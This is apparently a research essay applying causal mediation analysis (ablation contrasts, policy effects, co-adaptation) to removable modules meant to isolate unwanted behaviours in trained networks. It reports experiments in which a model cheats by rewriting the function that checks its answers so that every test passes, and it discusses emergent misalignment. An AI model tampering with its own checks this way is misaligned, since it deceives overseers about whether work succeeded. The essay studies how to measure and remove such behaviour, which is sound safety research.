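| 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.55 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | +0.04 |

With 0.05, the module did not help the deployed network, since removing it only undid the harm that adding it had caused. With 0.01, the method made the deployed network slightly worse. In both cases, the developer still sees a fall from 40% to 5%.

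In one experiment by Ward and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can cheat by rewriting the function that checks its answer. With both adapters on, it did this in up to 38% of attempts, substituting a test that always passes. With the unwanted adapter removed, it almost never cheated in any way, so the contrast is as much as 0.38. In a run with no intervention, the model used the same trick on most attempts, so the reduction relative to ordinary training was larger than the contrast, as in the first row of the table. But that run also lacked the module-off batches, and training collapsed in two of its three repetitions, so the module isn't the only difference.

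The unrouted control is a closer match. After the removal, it cheated on roughly 22% of attempts. If K_U denotes its kept weights, the effect of routing on the deployed network is Y(K⁺, 0) − Y(K_U, 0), or about −0.22. This differs from both the contrast and the full policy effect. The rest of the fall from "most attempts" came from other parts of the procedure, such as splitting what the model learns between two adapters and discarding one.

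Riché and colleagues measure the policy effect directly, by comparing their deployed model with one that had the same task training without the frozen inoculation adapter. In one setup, the training data are reckless recommendations about extreme sports, translated into French. The desired trait is answering in French, and the undesired trait is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. The model trained without the adapter learns both traits, and the comparison measures how much less emergent misalignment the deployed model learns.

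The desired trait has a policy effect too. Across nine setups, the basic version of the method strongly suppressed the undesired trait but kept less of the desired trait than two competing methods, one based on prompts and the other on activation steering, though the confidence intervals were wide. Neither a contrast nor a policy effect computed only on the undesired trait would have shown this drawback.

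A study from a different field indicates how much the effects of removal and retraining can differ. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, studied networks that label every position of a long sequence, such as a stretch of genome. Some of their blocks are meant to let the network use more distant positions. Tian removed these blocks from trained networks and also trained networks without them from scratch. Removal reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much as retraining did on simulated genomes and 16.1 times as much on real ones.

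With accuracy as the outcome, removing the module after training measures the total direct effect, and retraining without it measures the total effect. The policy effect is the total effect minus the total direct effect. Suppose that in a simulated comparison, retraining without the blocks lowers accuracy by one point, while removing them after training lowers it by 8.3 points. The policy effect is then −7.3 points, which means the remaining layers are 7.3 points less accurate than layers trained alone.

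Tian traced the discrepancy to normalization layers, which rescale a layer's values by their average and spread. When a layer computes these over the whole sequence, it passes a summary of the entire input to every position. On an artificial task, a network whose other layers reached only 9 positions scored 0.967, close to the 0.976 that perfect use of all 4,096 positions would allow. Deleting the blocks also deleted their normalization layers, while a network trained without the blocks got the summary from the normalization it still had. When the layers computed their statistics separately at each position, removal and retraining nearly agreed. The ratio therefore depends on the architecture and the task, and cannot be used to correct ablation results in general. The results show that the gap can be most of the measured effect, but they are little evidence of its size in modules meant to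 be removed, because these blocks were not.

### Presence in training and presence in use

Y(K⁺, 0) is a cross-world outcome under the definitions of natural effects. Estimating such an outcome in a study of patients would usually require an untestable assumption, but for a module, Y(K⁺, 0) is the behaviour of the network that the developer deploys.

The difficulty disappears because "the module is present" covers two facts, its presence in training and its presence in use. A developer can set these independently, so each of the four combinations is an ordinary experimental condition.

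The pill that doesn't cause the headache was an example of the same approach, which *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) develops using cigarettes. If nicotine affects the risk of a heart attack only by raising blood pressure, and the other components of smoke do not affect blood pressure, a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would measure Y(1, M(0)). Participants would have the blood pressure of non-smokers but would be exposed to all the other components of smoke.

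Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019) call the effects of such components *separable effects* in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*. They describe an invented prostate cancer trial with 1,000 patients in each group. In the treated group, 100 die of the cancer, compared with 200 on placebo. But 150 treated patients die of other causes, compared with 50 on placebo, and patients who die of other causes can no longer die of the cancer. The treatment might therefore seem to protect against cancer only because it kills patients in another way.

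Their remedy is to split the treatment into a component that acts on the cancer and a component that acts on other causes of death. The example drug, an estrogen, is thought to slow the cancer by suppressing testosterone and to harm the heart through clotting factors. Other drugs suppress testosterone without that harm, so the split is realistic. Patients could in principle receive both components, either one alone, or neither. An ordinary trial includes only patients who receive both or neither, so estimating the results for either component alone takes further assumptions.

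For a module, the four groups are these:

| Module in training | Module in use | Outcome | How a developer obtains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Y(K⁺, M) | Test the trained network |
| Yes | No | Y(K⁺, 0) | Switch the module off |
| No | No | Y(K⁻, 0) | Train again without the module |
| No | Yes | Y(K⁻, M) | Attach the module to the retrained network |

A drug trial includes the groups in which both treatment components are present or both are absent, whereas a developer who only ablates has the two groups in which the module was present in training. The ablation contrast is the separable effect of the module's presence in use, given its presence in training. The policy effect is the separable effect of its presence in training, given its absence in use. These two effects add up to the total effect, as they do for Stensrud and colleagues, and this requires no cross-world assumption.

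One objection to separable effects is that they concern treatments nobody has given. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) observes that they are about new, modified treatments, and that estimating them from existing data requires extra conditions on the components. Stensrud and colleagues accept that some splits are far-fetched. Statins seem to reduce both deaths and dementia by lowering cholesterol, so separating the two effects might require a surgically implanted device that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. The objection has little force for a removable module, because the developer actually plans to train the network with the module and use it without. The developer also doesn't have to estimate the missing groups from the available ones, since training the no-module run is expensive but possible.

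Separable effects can be read as direct and indirect effects when each component acts along its own path. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) examines cases where a component also affects common causes of the two events, which complicates that reading. For a module, the condition is that switching it off does not change the kept weights. Deployment ablation meets this condition by definition, but deleting the module and then training the kept weights to repair the damage does not, because the removal then also changes those weights, which are the mediator.

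The outcome in the last row of the table, Y(K⁻, M), requires taking M from the other run and attaching it to weights it never trained with, because a no-module run has no module of its own. Any developer with both networks can do this if their shapes match. With an inoculation adapter the combination is natural, since Riché and colleagues finish and freeze the adapter before the task training begins. With joint training, M has been fitted to K⁺, so a low score could reflect a poor match between M and K⁻. The pure direct effect, the total indirect effect and the interaction all use this outcome, but the ablation contrast and the policy effect don't.

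Chance affects the policy effect more than the contrast, because both terms of the contrast use the same kept weights, whereas K⁺ and K⁻ come from separate runs with different random choices. Y(K⁻, 0) is therefore best understood as an average over several no-module runs. In the arithmetic experiment, Ward and colleagues repeated each baseline three times and their own method eight times.

### The training data as treatment

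So far, every run has used the same data. But people who say that a behaviour is "in the module" usually mean that the module holds what the network learned from the data that taught the behaviour. For this claim, the treatment is those data, and every run includes a module during training. Let K₁ and M₁ be the kept weights and the module after training on all the data. Let K₀ and M₀ be the same parts from a filtered run, which leaves out the data that teach the behaviour. K₁ and M₁ are the K⁺ and M of the previous framing, so the deployed network is the same and its contrast is still 0.35.

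The module is now the mediator, and the kept weights make up the direct path. Calling this path "direct" is a convention, because the data can only affect later behaviour by changing parameters. If both sets of parameters counted as mediators, no direct effect would remain. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* splits an effect between two mediators by putting them in causal order, but it can't fully separate them if the earlier one affects the later one. In joint training, neither the module nor the kept weights come first in causal order. A developer can still run any combination of the finished parts, so all the quantities below are measurable, but it is less certain what they show about the course of training.

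With invented numbers, the six combinations look like this:

| | Module from all the data | Module from the filtered run | Module off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept weights from all the data | Y(K₁, M₁) = 0.40 | Y(K₁, M₀) = 0.12 | Y(K₁, 0) = 0.05 |
| Kept weights from the filtered run | Y(K₀, M₁) = 0.20 | Y(K₀, M₀) = 0.03 | Y(K₀, 0) = 0.01 |

The total effect of the data, with each run's own module on, is 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37. The controlled direct effect, with the module fixed at off, is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Their difference, 0.33, is the portion eliminated, the part of the data's effect that disappears when the module is off in both networks.

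The portion eliminated is close to the contrast of 0.35 but not equal to it. Rearranging the four terms gives the reason:

portion eliminated = [Y(K₁, M₁) − Y(K₁, 0)] − [Y(K₀, M₀) − Y(K₀, 0)]

The first bracket is the ablation contrast of the full run, and the second is that of the filtered run. The two quantities agree only if removing M₀ from the filtered run does not change the rate. Here, removing it changes the rate by 0.02, so the contrast is too large by 0.02.

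The effect that passes through the module is something else again. The total indirect effect keeps K₁ and replaces M₁ with M₀, the module as it would have been without the data. In the example it is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. Comparing it with the contrast gives

contrast − total indirect effect = Y(K₁, M₀) − Y(K₁, 0)

So the contrast equals the total indirect effect only if attaching M₀ to K₁ has the same effect as attaching no module. In the example, attaching M₀ raises the rate from 0.05 to 0.12, so the contrast overstates the total indirect effect by 0.07.

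One of these two conditions can hold without the other. For example, M₀ might contain some general skill at editing files. That skill would hardly affect the tampering rate when M₀ is attached to K₀, which has no tendency to tamper, but could affect it much more when M₀ is attached to K₁, which has learned a slight tendency to do so.

Whether M₀ holds anything depends on the training method. In the basic method of Ward and colleagues, unflagged attempts update both adapters, so the module would learn from honest attempts even if no attempt ever cheated. If instead only labelled examples can change the module, and an untrained module outputs zero, then a filtered run leaves the module as it started. M₀ is then the same as no module, and both conditions hold automatically. This argument requires the module to start at zero, because a module made of reserved neurons with random starting values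 affects the network before it has learned anything.

Swapping M₁ for M₀ is the training-data version of noising. Denoising corresponds to putting M₁ into the filtered network, which gives the pure indirect effect, 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. The difference between 0.28 and 0.17 is the mediated interaction, 0.11. The four-way decomposition of the total effect then reads

0.37 = 0.04 (controlled direct) + 0.05 (reference interaction) + 0.11 (mediated interaction) + 0.17 (pure indirect)

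The portion eliminated is the sum of the terms after the 0.04, which is 0.33. It includes every way in which the data's effect involves the module, including the reference interaction, which arises because K₁ responds more strongly than K₀ to a module that wasn't trained on the data. A developer who reports that removing the module eliminates 89% of the data's effect (0.33 of 0.37) hasn't shown that 89% of the effect passed through what the module learned from those data. The total indirect effect is 76% of the total effect, and the pure indirect effect is 46%.

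Epidemiologists have warned about the reverse confusion. According to *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, even if the pure indirect effect is half the total effect, blocking the intermediate variable would not necessarily prevent half of the outcomes.

### "Nothing was learned in the kept weights"

In this notation, the claim that the kept weights learned none of the behaviour has an exact form:

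Y(K₁, 0) − Y(K₀, 0) = 0

That is, the controlled direct effect of the data is zero when the module is off. The ablation contrast does not appear in the equation, and it can vary independently of the controlled direct effect. With a contrast of 0.35 and a deployed rate of 0.05, the controlled direct effect is 0 if the filtered network also tampers on 5% of exercises, and 0.04 if it tampers on 1%. Either value would also be possible with a contrast of 0.90.

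In medicine, controlled direct effects are distrusted because the intervention is often imaginary. *Illustrating Implications of Misaligned Causal Questions and Statistics*, for example, defines one by an intervention that "(somehow)" prevents all competing events. Switching off a module, by contrast, is a well-defined operation. The practical difficulty is in obtaining Y(K₀, 0), which requires a filtered run.

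A very low rate after ablation does part of the work without one. A rate can't be negative, so

Y(K₁, 0) − Y(K₀, 0) ≤ Y(K₁, 0)

If the deployed network tampers on 5% of exercises, the data can't have raised its rate by more than 5 points. Ward and colleagues describe reward hacking in the arithmetic experiment as "entirely localized" to the discarded adapter. This bound supports them, because the rate after removal was nearly zero, so the reward-hacking data can have added almost nothing to the deployed network's rate on those prompts. They also ran the discarded adapter without the retained one, which tests whether it can produce the behaviour on its own. That outcome resembles Y(K₀, M₁), except that the remaining weights come from the starting model rather than a filtered run.

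The bound gives no lower limit, and the data may have reduced the rate. The starting model cheated on 4.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning, so zero isn't the natural baseline. When the outcome is a score for predicting text from a dangerous field, there is usually no useful floor, so the filtered run is necessary.

The claim also depends on what Y measures. Suppose the kept weights have the ability to tamper but not the tendency. The controlled direct effect will be small if Y is the rate of tampering, but could be large if Y is the rate of success when a user asks the model to tamper. Researchers can measure both outcomes on the same networks, but only the second would reveal the ability.

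Many studies use a filtered run that never had a module. The clean-data model of Riché and colleagues is one, since it trains on examples of the desired trait alone with no inoculation adapter attached. Write K_F for the weights of such a run. The comparison of the deployed network with it splits in two:

Y(K₁, 0) − Y(K_F, 0) = [Y(K₁, 0) − Y(K₀, 0)] + [Y(K₀, 0) − Y(K_F, 0)]

The first bracket is what the kept weights learned from the data. The second is the effect of training with a module on harmless data and then removing it. If the result is near zero, the network behaves like one that never saw the data, which is good for deployment. But the kept weights could still have learned some of the behaviour if removing the module made the network worse at everything, including tampering.

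K_F also connects the two choices of treatment. Suppose Y(K_F, 0) is 0.01. Without a module, the data raise the tampering rate by 59 percentage points, from 0.01 to 0.60. When a module is present during training and then removed, they raise it by only 4 points, from 0.01 to 0.05. The 55-point difference is how much less the kept weights learned to tamper because the module was there. If the no-module run had reached only 0.05, the data would have had the same 4-point effect with or without a module, and the module would not have caused the low rate in the deployed network.

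### The runs that each question needs

In every row below, the developer already has the network trained on all the data with its module. The network's parts are called K⁺ and M in one notation and K₁ and M₁ in the other.

| Question | Estimand | Further training runs |
|---|---|---|
| How much does switching off the module change this network? | Y(K⁺, M) − Y(K⁺, 0), the module's total direct effect | None |
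| Is the deployed network better than one that never had a module? | Y(K⁺, 0) − Y(K⁻, 0), the module's pure indirect effect | No-module run |
| Did routing improve the deployed network? | Y(K⁺, 0) − Y(K_U, 0) | Unrouted control |
| Does the module's effect depend on the weights it trained with? | Y(K⁺, M) − Y(K⁻, M) − Y(K⁺, 0) + Y(K⁻, 0), the interaction | No-module run, tested with and without M |
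| Did the kept weights learn the behaviour from the data? | Y(K₁, 0) − Y(K₀, 0), the data's controlled direct effect | Filtered run with a module |
| How much of the data's effect disappears with the module off? | Contrast of the full run minus contrast of the filtered run, the portion eliminated | Filtered run with a module |
| How much of the data's effect passes through what the module learned from them? | Y(K₁, M₁) − Y(K₁, M₀), the total indirect effect | Filtered run with a module, to supply M₀ |
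| Does the deployed network behave as if it had never seen the data? | Y(K₁, 0) − Y(K_F, 0) | Filtered run without a module |

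## How training together makes the two parts depend on each other

Training with the module and training without it produce different kept weights, K⁺ and K⁻, even with the same data and step size, because every parameter's update depends on the error of the whole network. If the module already produces the right output on an example, the error is small and the kept weights hardly change. The same holds in reverse, so each part learns little of what the other already does well. The resulting dependence between the kept weights and the module is called *co-adaptation*.

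### Two numbers and one target

The smallest possible case has one kept weight k, one module parameter m, and the output y = k + m. Let y be a score for the unwanted behaviour, and suppose that every training example rewards a score of 1. With the loss ½(1 − k − m)², both parameters receive the same update:

k ← k + η(1 − k − m)

m ← m + η(1 − k − m)

Here η is the step size, and the term in brackets is the error, which both updates share. Suppose both parameters start at 0 and η is 0.1. The error is 1 at first, so each parameter moves to 0.1. The error is then 0.8, so each moves by another 0.08. Each step reduces the error by a fifth, and both parameters approach 0.5. If k is trained without the module, m stays at 0 and k approaches 1. Ablating the module after joint training therefore removes half of the behaviour, even though k would have learned all of it if trained alone.

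| Steps | Module on | Module off | Ablation contrast | No-module run | Reduction due to the module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.271 | 0.027 |
| 7 | 0.790 | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.522 | 0.127 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.878 | 0.384 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

After one step the module has made no difference to k, because both runs started with the same error, but the contrast is already 0.1. The contrast matches the reduction only in the limit, when both runs have reached the target. Ablating earlier overstates the module's effect on the kept weights.

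Every pair with k + m = 1 fits the data perfectly, so how the two parts divide the behaviour depends on the step sizes and starting values, not on the loss. If both start at zero and m learns r times as fast as k, k ends at 1/(1 + r). If the module has nine such parameters, all added to the output and learning at the same speed as k, k ends at 0.1 even without routing. If earlier training had already brought k to 0.8, k and a single m learning at the same speed would split the remaining 0.2 equally, and k would end at 0.9.

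The interaction in this model is zero because the finished module adds 0.5 to its own network and would add the same amount to the no-module network. So two parts can shape each other throughout training and still show no interaction afterwards.

### A frozen module and a routed one

If the module is frozen at 1.4 before k starts to learn, the score is too high from the outset, the error is negative, and k falls until k + 1.4 = 1, which gives k = −0.4. With the module off, the network scores −0.4, below the untrained network's score of 0. The kept weight learned from these data to offset the module's excess, which is gone once the module is off. Someone who saw only the drop from 1 to −0.4 might wrongly conclude that the weight had learned nothing of the behaviour. k would stay at 0 only if the module were frozen at exactly 1.

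For gradient routing, suppose that a monitor flags a share p of the examples, and that flagged examples update only m, at double strength. On average k then moves by (1 − p) times the error at each step and m by (1 − p) + 2p = 1 + p times the error. The two speeds add up to 2, so

k = (1 − p)/2 and m = (1 + p)/2

With half of the examples flagged, k ends at 0.25.

| Training | Score after any module is removed |
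|---|---|
| No module, all examples | 1 |
| No module, flagged half filtered out | 1 |
| Module, no routing | 0.5 |
| Module, flagged half routed at normal strength | 0.33 |
| Module, flagged half routed at double strength | 0.25 |
| Module frozen at 1.4 | −0.4 |

Filtering doesn't help here, because the examples that the monitor missed teach the same target, and k still reaches it, only more slowly. Routing does better with the same flags, but most of the fall from 1 to 0.25 comes from having a second part that shares the error. That accounts for 0.5 of the fall, and routing accounts for the other 0.25. The unrouted control separates these two contributions.

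### What the model assumes

The model assumes that both parts are equally able to produce the behaviour and that every example teaches the same thing. It also assumes plain gradient descent, starting from zero and run until no error remains, on a fixed set of examples. Reinforcement learning does not have a fixed set of examples.

The most important assumption is that the module is on for every example. Suppose instead that it is off for some share of them, however small. If the target on those examples is 0, only k = 0 and m = 1 fit all the data, and the ablation succeeds completely. If the target is 1, because examples of the unwanted behaviour were included by mistake, only k = 1 and m = 0 fit, and the module ends up contributing nothing. A small share moves the values in the same direction as a large one, but takes a long time to have its full effect. Module-off batches help to keep the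 deployed network usable. However, *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda by two of the developers of gradient routing, warns that these batches need care when the labels are imperfect, since the ablated network could learn the harmful capability from them.

The result also depends on the choice to add the parts. Suppose instead that y = k × m, with the same target, and both parts start at 0.1, since neither would ever move from exactly 0. The update for k is now the error multiplied by m, so a larger m makes k learn faster, and vice versa. With equal step sizes, both reach 1. The parts contribute equally, as they did in the sum, but switching the module off now gives a score of 0 and removes the whole behaviour. The remaining weight, k, still holds its share of the mechanism, and any later training that supplied a new m would bring the behaviour back.

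### Parts that only work together

The older literature on co-adaptation is mostly about parts that need each other, as in the product. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, described feature detectors that help only in the context of several specific others. Together, such detectors fit the training data but do badly on new data. The paper's remedy, *dropout*, omits each hidden unit with probability 0.5 each time a training example is presented, so that no unit can depend on another being there. On a standard set of handwritten digits, dropout cut the errors of an ordinary network from 160 to about 130, and to about 110 when a fifth of the input pixels were also omitted. The paper compares this effect to a theory of sexual reproduction in which reshuffling genes breaks up sets that work only in combination.

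Dropout also changes the outcome in the additive model. If training omits k and m independently, each half of the time, the best fit is k = m = 2/3, so removing the module leaves two thirds of the behaviour instead of half. A removable module is meant to make the kept weights rely on it for the unwanted behaviour but not for useful skills. Dropout is a general remedy for co-adaptation, so it also reduces the reliance that the method needs.

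In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested whether a network's upper layers can relearn to work with its lower layers. They trained an eight-layer image classifier on 500 categories, froze its first few layers, replaced the layers above with random ones, and trained those on the same images. The network recovered its original accuracy when only the first one or two layers were frozen. When they froze the layers up to the middle of the network, particularly up to layer 4 or 5, it stayed less accurate than the original, even though the frozen layers had already supported a good solution. Freezing nearly all the layers did little damage, presumably because only one or two had to be relearned. The loss disappeared when the researchers let the lower layers train too.

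Yosinski and colleagues call this *fragile co-adaptation*, meaning that gradient descent found the solution only because the layers had learned together. *Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization* (2019) also attributes co-adaptation to the naive joint optimization of two blocks. Yosinski's experiment cuts a network between stacked layers, where the upper part's only input is the lower part's output. A removable module usually sits beside the kept weights and adds to their output, so removing it may do less harm. However, deployment ablation does not let the kept weights relearn anything.

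### Absorption and entanglement

In the additive model, routing left k at 0.25 even though k had plenty of opportunity to learn the behaviour from the unflagged examples, because m had already reduced the error on them. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption* and describe it in three steps. Routing a limited set of examples to a region of the network creates features there that are relevant to a broader task. Those features then contribute to predictions on related, unrouted examples and reduce the errors on them. As a result, the rest of the network does not learn the features again.

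The second step requires the module to be on for the unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix and saw no absorption in DEMix, which has one expert block for labelled text and another for everything else, and runs only one of them on any given text. In the additive model, an unlabelled example that runs without the module has the error 1 − k, so training pushes k to 1 as if the module did not exist. The same problem arises when a developer puts an adjustable gate on the module. *Selective modularity* notes that a gate makes removal less disruptive, because the network has sometimes run with the module nearly off, but that the rest of the network learns from harmful examples if the gate is at zero on them.

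Absorption may not happen in a real network, because what the module learned from labelled examples may not help with unlabelled ones that are phrased differently or use another trick. The error on those examples then stays large, and the kept weights learn from it. The additive model can't show this because it uses one number for all examples. Whether absorption happens therefore depends on how far the module's learning generalizes, and the evidence is mixed. The agenda also lists as open questions whether absorbing features reinforce themselves and whether the same features are absorbed from one run to the next.

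*Entanglement* means that, under a given learning algorithm, learning some capabilities in a set also produces others. The agenda's example is a small network trained to compress and reconstruct images of the digits 0 to 4. Its compressed code also allows accurate reconstruction of the digits 5 to 9, which were not in its training data. Absorption depends on entanglement, because without it a module trained on labelled examples would be no use on unlabelled ones. But entanglement also limits what removing a module can take out of the network. If the kept weights are trained on harmless biology texts with the module off, and doing well on those texts requires most of the knowledge needed to answer a weapons question, the kept weights will learn that knowledge from the harmless texts. If the module absorbs the shared knowledge instead, removing it also removes some of the network's knowledge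 of biology.

### A witness who changes the story

It is also hard to say what each part learned on its own, because the updates of k and m depend on each other. The value of k at step 100 enters the error, so it affects m at step 101, which affects k at step 102. In a mediation analysis where the training data are the treatment, the finished module is the mediator, and the network's behaviour is the outcome, the kept weights at step 100 are a *treatment-induced confounder*. This is because the data affect them, and they affect both the mediator and, through the finished kept weights, the outcome.

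*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when such a variable makes an effect impossible to estimate. Its example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug. In the paper's simplified account, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia must then have the value it takes with AZT along the direct path to survival and the value it takes without AZT along the path through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their testimony. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only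 through the painkillers.

They prove that no set of experiments can settle the question about antibiotics without further assumptions. The proof constructs two populations that every experiment would find identical. In a version with patients, each population has three equally common types, and a treatment reduces the share with some condition from two thirds to one third:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
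|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | Ill only if treated | Ill only if untreated | Ill only if untreated |
| Population B | Ill either way | Ill only if untreated | Never ill |

The shares are the same in both populations, but the effect along a single path depends on how often the same person would be ill in both situations, which differs between the populations.

For a network, the corresponding quantity is the effect the data has through the module alone. To isolate it, the kept weights at step 100 would need to influence the module with the values they have when the data is included, but influence the finished kept weights with the values they have when it is left out. Combining finished parts from runs with and without the data does not isolate this effect, because the kept weights in each run have already affected the module's updates during training.

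We can fully separate the effects in the additive model because its updates are linear, and Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception to their result. If k learned as though m had stayed at 0, it would reach 1, and m would also reach 1 if it learned as though k had stayed at 0. These add up to 2, but the trained network scores 1, because each part lowered the other by 0.5 during training. Deleting the module removes the 0.5 in m but does not undo the policy effect, which is the −0.5 that the module caused in k.

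In a real network the updates are nonlinear, and the size of each path's contribution depends on what happened along the others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that a finished transformer also has recanting witnesses, because every component has a path around it. Splitting the treatment into components does not remove the difficulty. Robins and colleagues prove that this approach stays closely tied to the older definitions except when there is a recanting witness. The split between a module's presence in training and its presence in use still works, because it involves only whole training runs, not what one part learned alone.

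### Whether to call it confounding

Co-adaptation may seem to confound the ablation, because the kept weights are a common cause of the finished module and the behaviour. Epidemiologists call variables in this position confounders.

An ablation gives an unbiased measurement of the effect of switching off this module in this network, however much the two parts came to depend on each other during training, because the kept weights are the same in both conditions. Confounding can bias a comparison between people who chose to take aspirin and people who did not, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

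The contrast between running the network with the module on and with it off does not support claims about learning, such as "the kept weights would not have shown this behaviour anyway" or "the data taught only the module". Such claims don't match the estimand, and only another training run helps with that mismatch. The usual remedies for confounding don't help, because randomizing which prompts run with the module off would change nothing, and there is nothing to adjust for within one network.

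The word "confounded" does fit a study that compares many networks. Suppose someone collected a hundred finished networks and found that those with stronger modules misbehave less after ablation. The correlation would be confounded in the ordinary sense, because the size of the module, the order of the data and the progress of the kept weights could all affect both the module's strength and the network's behavior after ablation.

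### Compensation while the network runs

A trained network can also appear to compensate for a missing part without any change in its weights. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed from the answer's score. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

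In run-time compensation, the kept weights are fixed but compute something different because their input has changed. This differs from co-adaptation, which changes the weights themselves during training. When a developer measures a network with its module off, the result already includes any run-time compensation, which will also occur in use. The compensation therefore does not distort the deployed rate, but it can make the module's contribution look smaller than it was while the module was on.

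Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on general text after ablating single attention heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models. It was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Part of it, perhaps 30%, needs no backup component. The final normalization divides by the overall size of the signal, and removing a head usually makes the signal smaller, so the normalization amplifies what remains. They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

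Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one. Instead of deleting a component, they changed its signal by degrees, from its normal value to the value it has on a statement of the opposite truth value, and measured how later units responded. If a backup switched on when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. They found straight lines:

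contribution = own part + γ × signal

Of 81 later units in four language models, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The units with negative slopes are *counterweights*, which oppose the earlier component in the intact network. Suppose a module adds 1.0 to a score and a counterweight subtracts 0.3 in response. Removing the module lowers the score by 0.7, so an observer who expected a drop of 1.0 would report a repair of 0.3, even though nothing switched on to compensate.

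The straight lines also predicted intermediate signal strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit. But the researchers tested only the narrow task of judging statements true or false, and the units came from a list chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The result explains many cases of apparent backup without showing that all the variation Rushing and Nanda saw on general text has the same source.

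The kept weight of −0.4 that the frozen module produced is constant, so it remains after the module is removed and pushes the score below zero. A counterweight opposes the module's signal in proportion to its strength, so its effect disappears when the module is removed. Joint training could produce either one, and they would look alike as long as the module stayed on.

### Knockdown and knockout

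Biologists have also found that removing a part can have a different effect from developing without it. A *knockdown* reduces the amount of a gene's product, for example with a molecule that blocks its translation into protein, while a *knockout* disables the gene itself. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) compares the two for *egfl7*, a zebrafish gene active in blood vessels. Knockdown embryos had severe vascular defects, but knockout fish looked almost normal and grew into fertile adults.

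To test whether the blocking molecule was simply toxic, Rossi and colleagues injected it into a mixed brood and picked out 42 embryos with defects. Only one was a knockout, though about a quarter would be expected by chance, so the molecule did most of its harm by blocking *egfl7*. Related genes called emilins were also more active in the knockouts, but not in the knockdown embryos. When the researchers gave knockdown embryos extra emilin RNA, many recovered. Similarly, k grows to 1 in training without the module, while ablating the module after joint training leaves k at the 0.5 it reached during that training.

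The parallel is loose because the compensation seems to have different causes in the two cases. In a network, the missing function leaves an error, and the other parameters change to reduce it. In the fish, the trigger seems to come before the loss of function. The relative of another protein, Vegfaa, became more active in mutants, but not when Rossi and colleagues blocked Vegfaa's function. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a 2024 review, attributes the response to the breakdown of the mutant gene's faulty RNA, and adds that the response doesn't always occur.

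*Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) offers a closer match, comparing genes lost late with genes absent from the start. Resting mouse cells can start dividing again when researchers delete the tumour suppressor RB1, but resting cells from mice that never had RB1 cannot, at least partly because a related protein, p107, has become more abundant in them.

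## What is put in the removed module's place

Unlike deleting a gene, ablating a network component requires replacing its output with something, because the next layer always needs a list of numbers as input. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) makes this point about transformers, which have no null value for a component's output.

So far, the 0 in Y(k, 0) has meant that the module's output is a list of zeros. More generally, Y(k, v) is the rate when the developer replaces the module's output with v. Each v gives its own contrast, Y(K⁺, M) − Y(K⁺, v), just as fixing the aspirin at zero, one or three tablets gave three different direct effects of the drug. The main candidates for v are zero, the module's average output, the output of the module with its parameters reset to their starting values, and the output of a module from a filtered run.

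### One network and three answers

Suppose a model tampers with the tests whenever an internal score is above zero. The kept weights always contribute −1.5 to it. The module contributes 3 on half of the exercises (group A) and 1 on the other half (group B), so the model tampers only on group A. A module from a filtered run would contribute 2 on group A and 1 on group B.

| In the module's place | Score on A | Score on B | Tampering rate | Contrast |
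|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained module | 1.5 | −0.5 | 50% | |
| Zero | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0% | 50 points |
| The module's average output, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | −50 points |
| The module from the filtered run | 0.5 | −0.5 | 50% | 0 |

Replacing the module's output with zero makes the module seem to cause all of the tampering, while replacing it with the average makes the module seem to prevent tampering on half of the exercises. Both results are correct, because the two replacements remove different parts of the output. The module adds 2 to the tampering score on every exercise, then adds another 1 on group A and subtracts 1 on group B. Zero removes both parts, while the average removes only the part that varies. The last row shows that what the module learned from the tampering data raised the score on group A, but not by enough to change the tampering rate.

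### Zero and the average

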